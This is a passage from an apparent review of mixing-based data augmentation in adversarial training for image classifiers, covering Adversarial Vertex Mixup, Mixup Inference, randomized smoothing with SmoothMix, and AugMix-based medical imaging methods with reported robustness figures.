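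Lamb and colleagues suggest that adversarial training tends to make networks keep too much detail about individual images, and that mixing counteracts this. They froze each network's features and trained a small classifier on them to reproduce 10,000 random labels. The classifier reached 92% accuracy with ordinary features and 97% with adversarially trained ones, but only 71% when adversarial training included Manifold Mixup.

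Adding mixing to adversarial training does not always help. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, tried Mixup, Cutout and CutMix with a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, applying them before or after generating the attacks. Accuracy under the PGD-20 attack was 42.1% without these augmentations and between 27.6% and 40.9% with them.

The ranking changed under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which maximises a different loss function. Against this attack, applying CutMix before the attack raised accuracy from 40.6% to 48.4%. But an attacker can choose between attacks, and against whichever worked better in each case, accuracy was about 41% both with this version of CutMix and without mixing. CutMix also lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 62.6%.

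### Adversarial Vertex Mixup and overfitting

*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) blends each image with an exaggerated adversarial version of itself instead of with another image. PGD finds a change δ to the image x, and the method multiplies δ by γ, usually 2, to get the adversarial vertex x + γδ. The model trains on a random point between the image and the vertex, with a less certain label the closer the point is to the vertex.

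On CIFAR-10, the clean image has a one-hot label, and the vertex has a label that gives every class 10%. A quarter of the way from the clean image to the vertex, the image is x + 0.5δ, and its label gives 77.5% to the correct class and 2.5% to each of the others. The ordinary adversarial example is halfway to the vertex, and its label gives the correct class 55%.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. All three networks used PGD during training.

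| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.9 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| With label smoothing (0.8 for the right class) | 87.3 | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| With Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 93.2 | 58.2 | 53.6 |

Adversarial Vertex Mixup improved accuracy by 11.9 points under PGD but by only 6.3 under CW, and label smoothing alone gave about half of the CW gain. Lee and colleagues infer that the method closely fits the attacks used in training and may not withstand others. Combining it with Feature Scatter, which generates attacks in a more varied way, gave 82.3% accuracy under PGD-20 and 71.9% under CW, but with other label settings the combination's PGD accuracy fell as low as 53.4%. This sensitivity is a reason to test the method with attacks designed against it.

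Adversarially trained networks also overfit to the attacks on their training images. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, networks given ordinary adversarial training began to lose robustness on validation images about halfway through training, while those trained with Adversarial Vertex Mixup kept improving.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) addressed the same problem in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* by combining CutMix with weight averaging, which tests a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones. With this averaging, CutMix reduced overfitting and raised robust accuracy. Their best network classified 60.07% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks with a budget of 8/255, without extra training data. Huang, Tao and colleagues did not report using weight averaging, which may be one reason CutMix did not help in their tests.

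### Mixup at test time

*A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) distinguishes methods that classify the test image as it is from Mixup Inference, which blends it first. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, applied this to networks already trained with Mixup. They blend the input with several randomly chosen clean images and average the predictions:

prediction(x) = (1/N) Σ_k f(λx + (1 − λ)x_k)

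With λ = 0.6, a change of 8/255 to the input shrinks to 4.8/255 in the blend. Because the partners are random, the attacker also doesn't know exactly which image the network will process. But the original image fades by the same factor as the attack, so the method depends on the network responding almost linearly to blends.

One version draws partners from the class the network first predicts, and the other draws them from the remaining classes. For an ideally linear network, the first version leaves predictions on clean images unchanged. The second lowers the right class's probability to λ, but when an attack has caused a wrong prediction, its partners don't add evidence for that wrong class.

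Pang and colleagues reported that Mixup Inference improved robustness even against attacks adapted to it. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented it, along with 12 other defences. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021) reports that their attack left Mixup Inference no better than ordinary PGD adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence, including any processing of the input. If a defence has random parts, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

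### Certified robustness

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving that no change below a certain size can alter a prediction. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of width σ and chooses the most frequent class. If that class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

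where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is 0.64. Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, that is a change of about 3/255 per value. In practice, the guarantee holds only with high probability, because testers estimate p_A and p_B from a finite number of noisy copies.

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) uses mixing to train smoothed classifiers. The method searches for adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier, blends them with the original images and shifts the labels towards equal probability for every class. This reduces overconfidence on images far from the training data, and Jeong and colleagues reported better certified robustness than with earlier training methods.

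### AugMix with adversarial training

AugMix and adversarial training address different problems, so researchers have combined them. RobustAugMix, from 2022, replaces one of the two AugMix images in the consistency loss with an adversarial example:

loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + w · JS(f(x), f(AugMix(x)), f(x + δ))

The loss compares the label only with the prediction for the clean image. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) proposes RTDA, which changes the first term to ℓ(f(x + δ), y). The network must then classify the attacked image correctly and also give similar predictions for all three versions.

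The study tested both methods with PGD-20 on three kinds of medical image:

- On chest X-rays, RTDA was more robust than RobustAugMix, but plain adversarial training beat it by three to five points under stronger attacks.
- On mammograms, RTDA beat every other method, including adversarial training, over most of the range of attack strengths.
- On lung ultrasound, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with about 30% for RobustAugMix. Adversarial training was at least as robust throughout, and RTDA lost some clean accuracy.

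RTDA was also more robust than plain adversarial training to changes in contrast, measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. But RTDA's training included contrast changes like those in the test, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar changes, such as a different scanner. The ultrasound set contains only 195 videos, cut into 3,119 frames. If frames from one video appear in both training and test data, the reported accuracies are too high.
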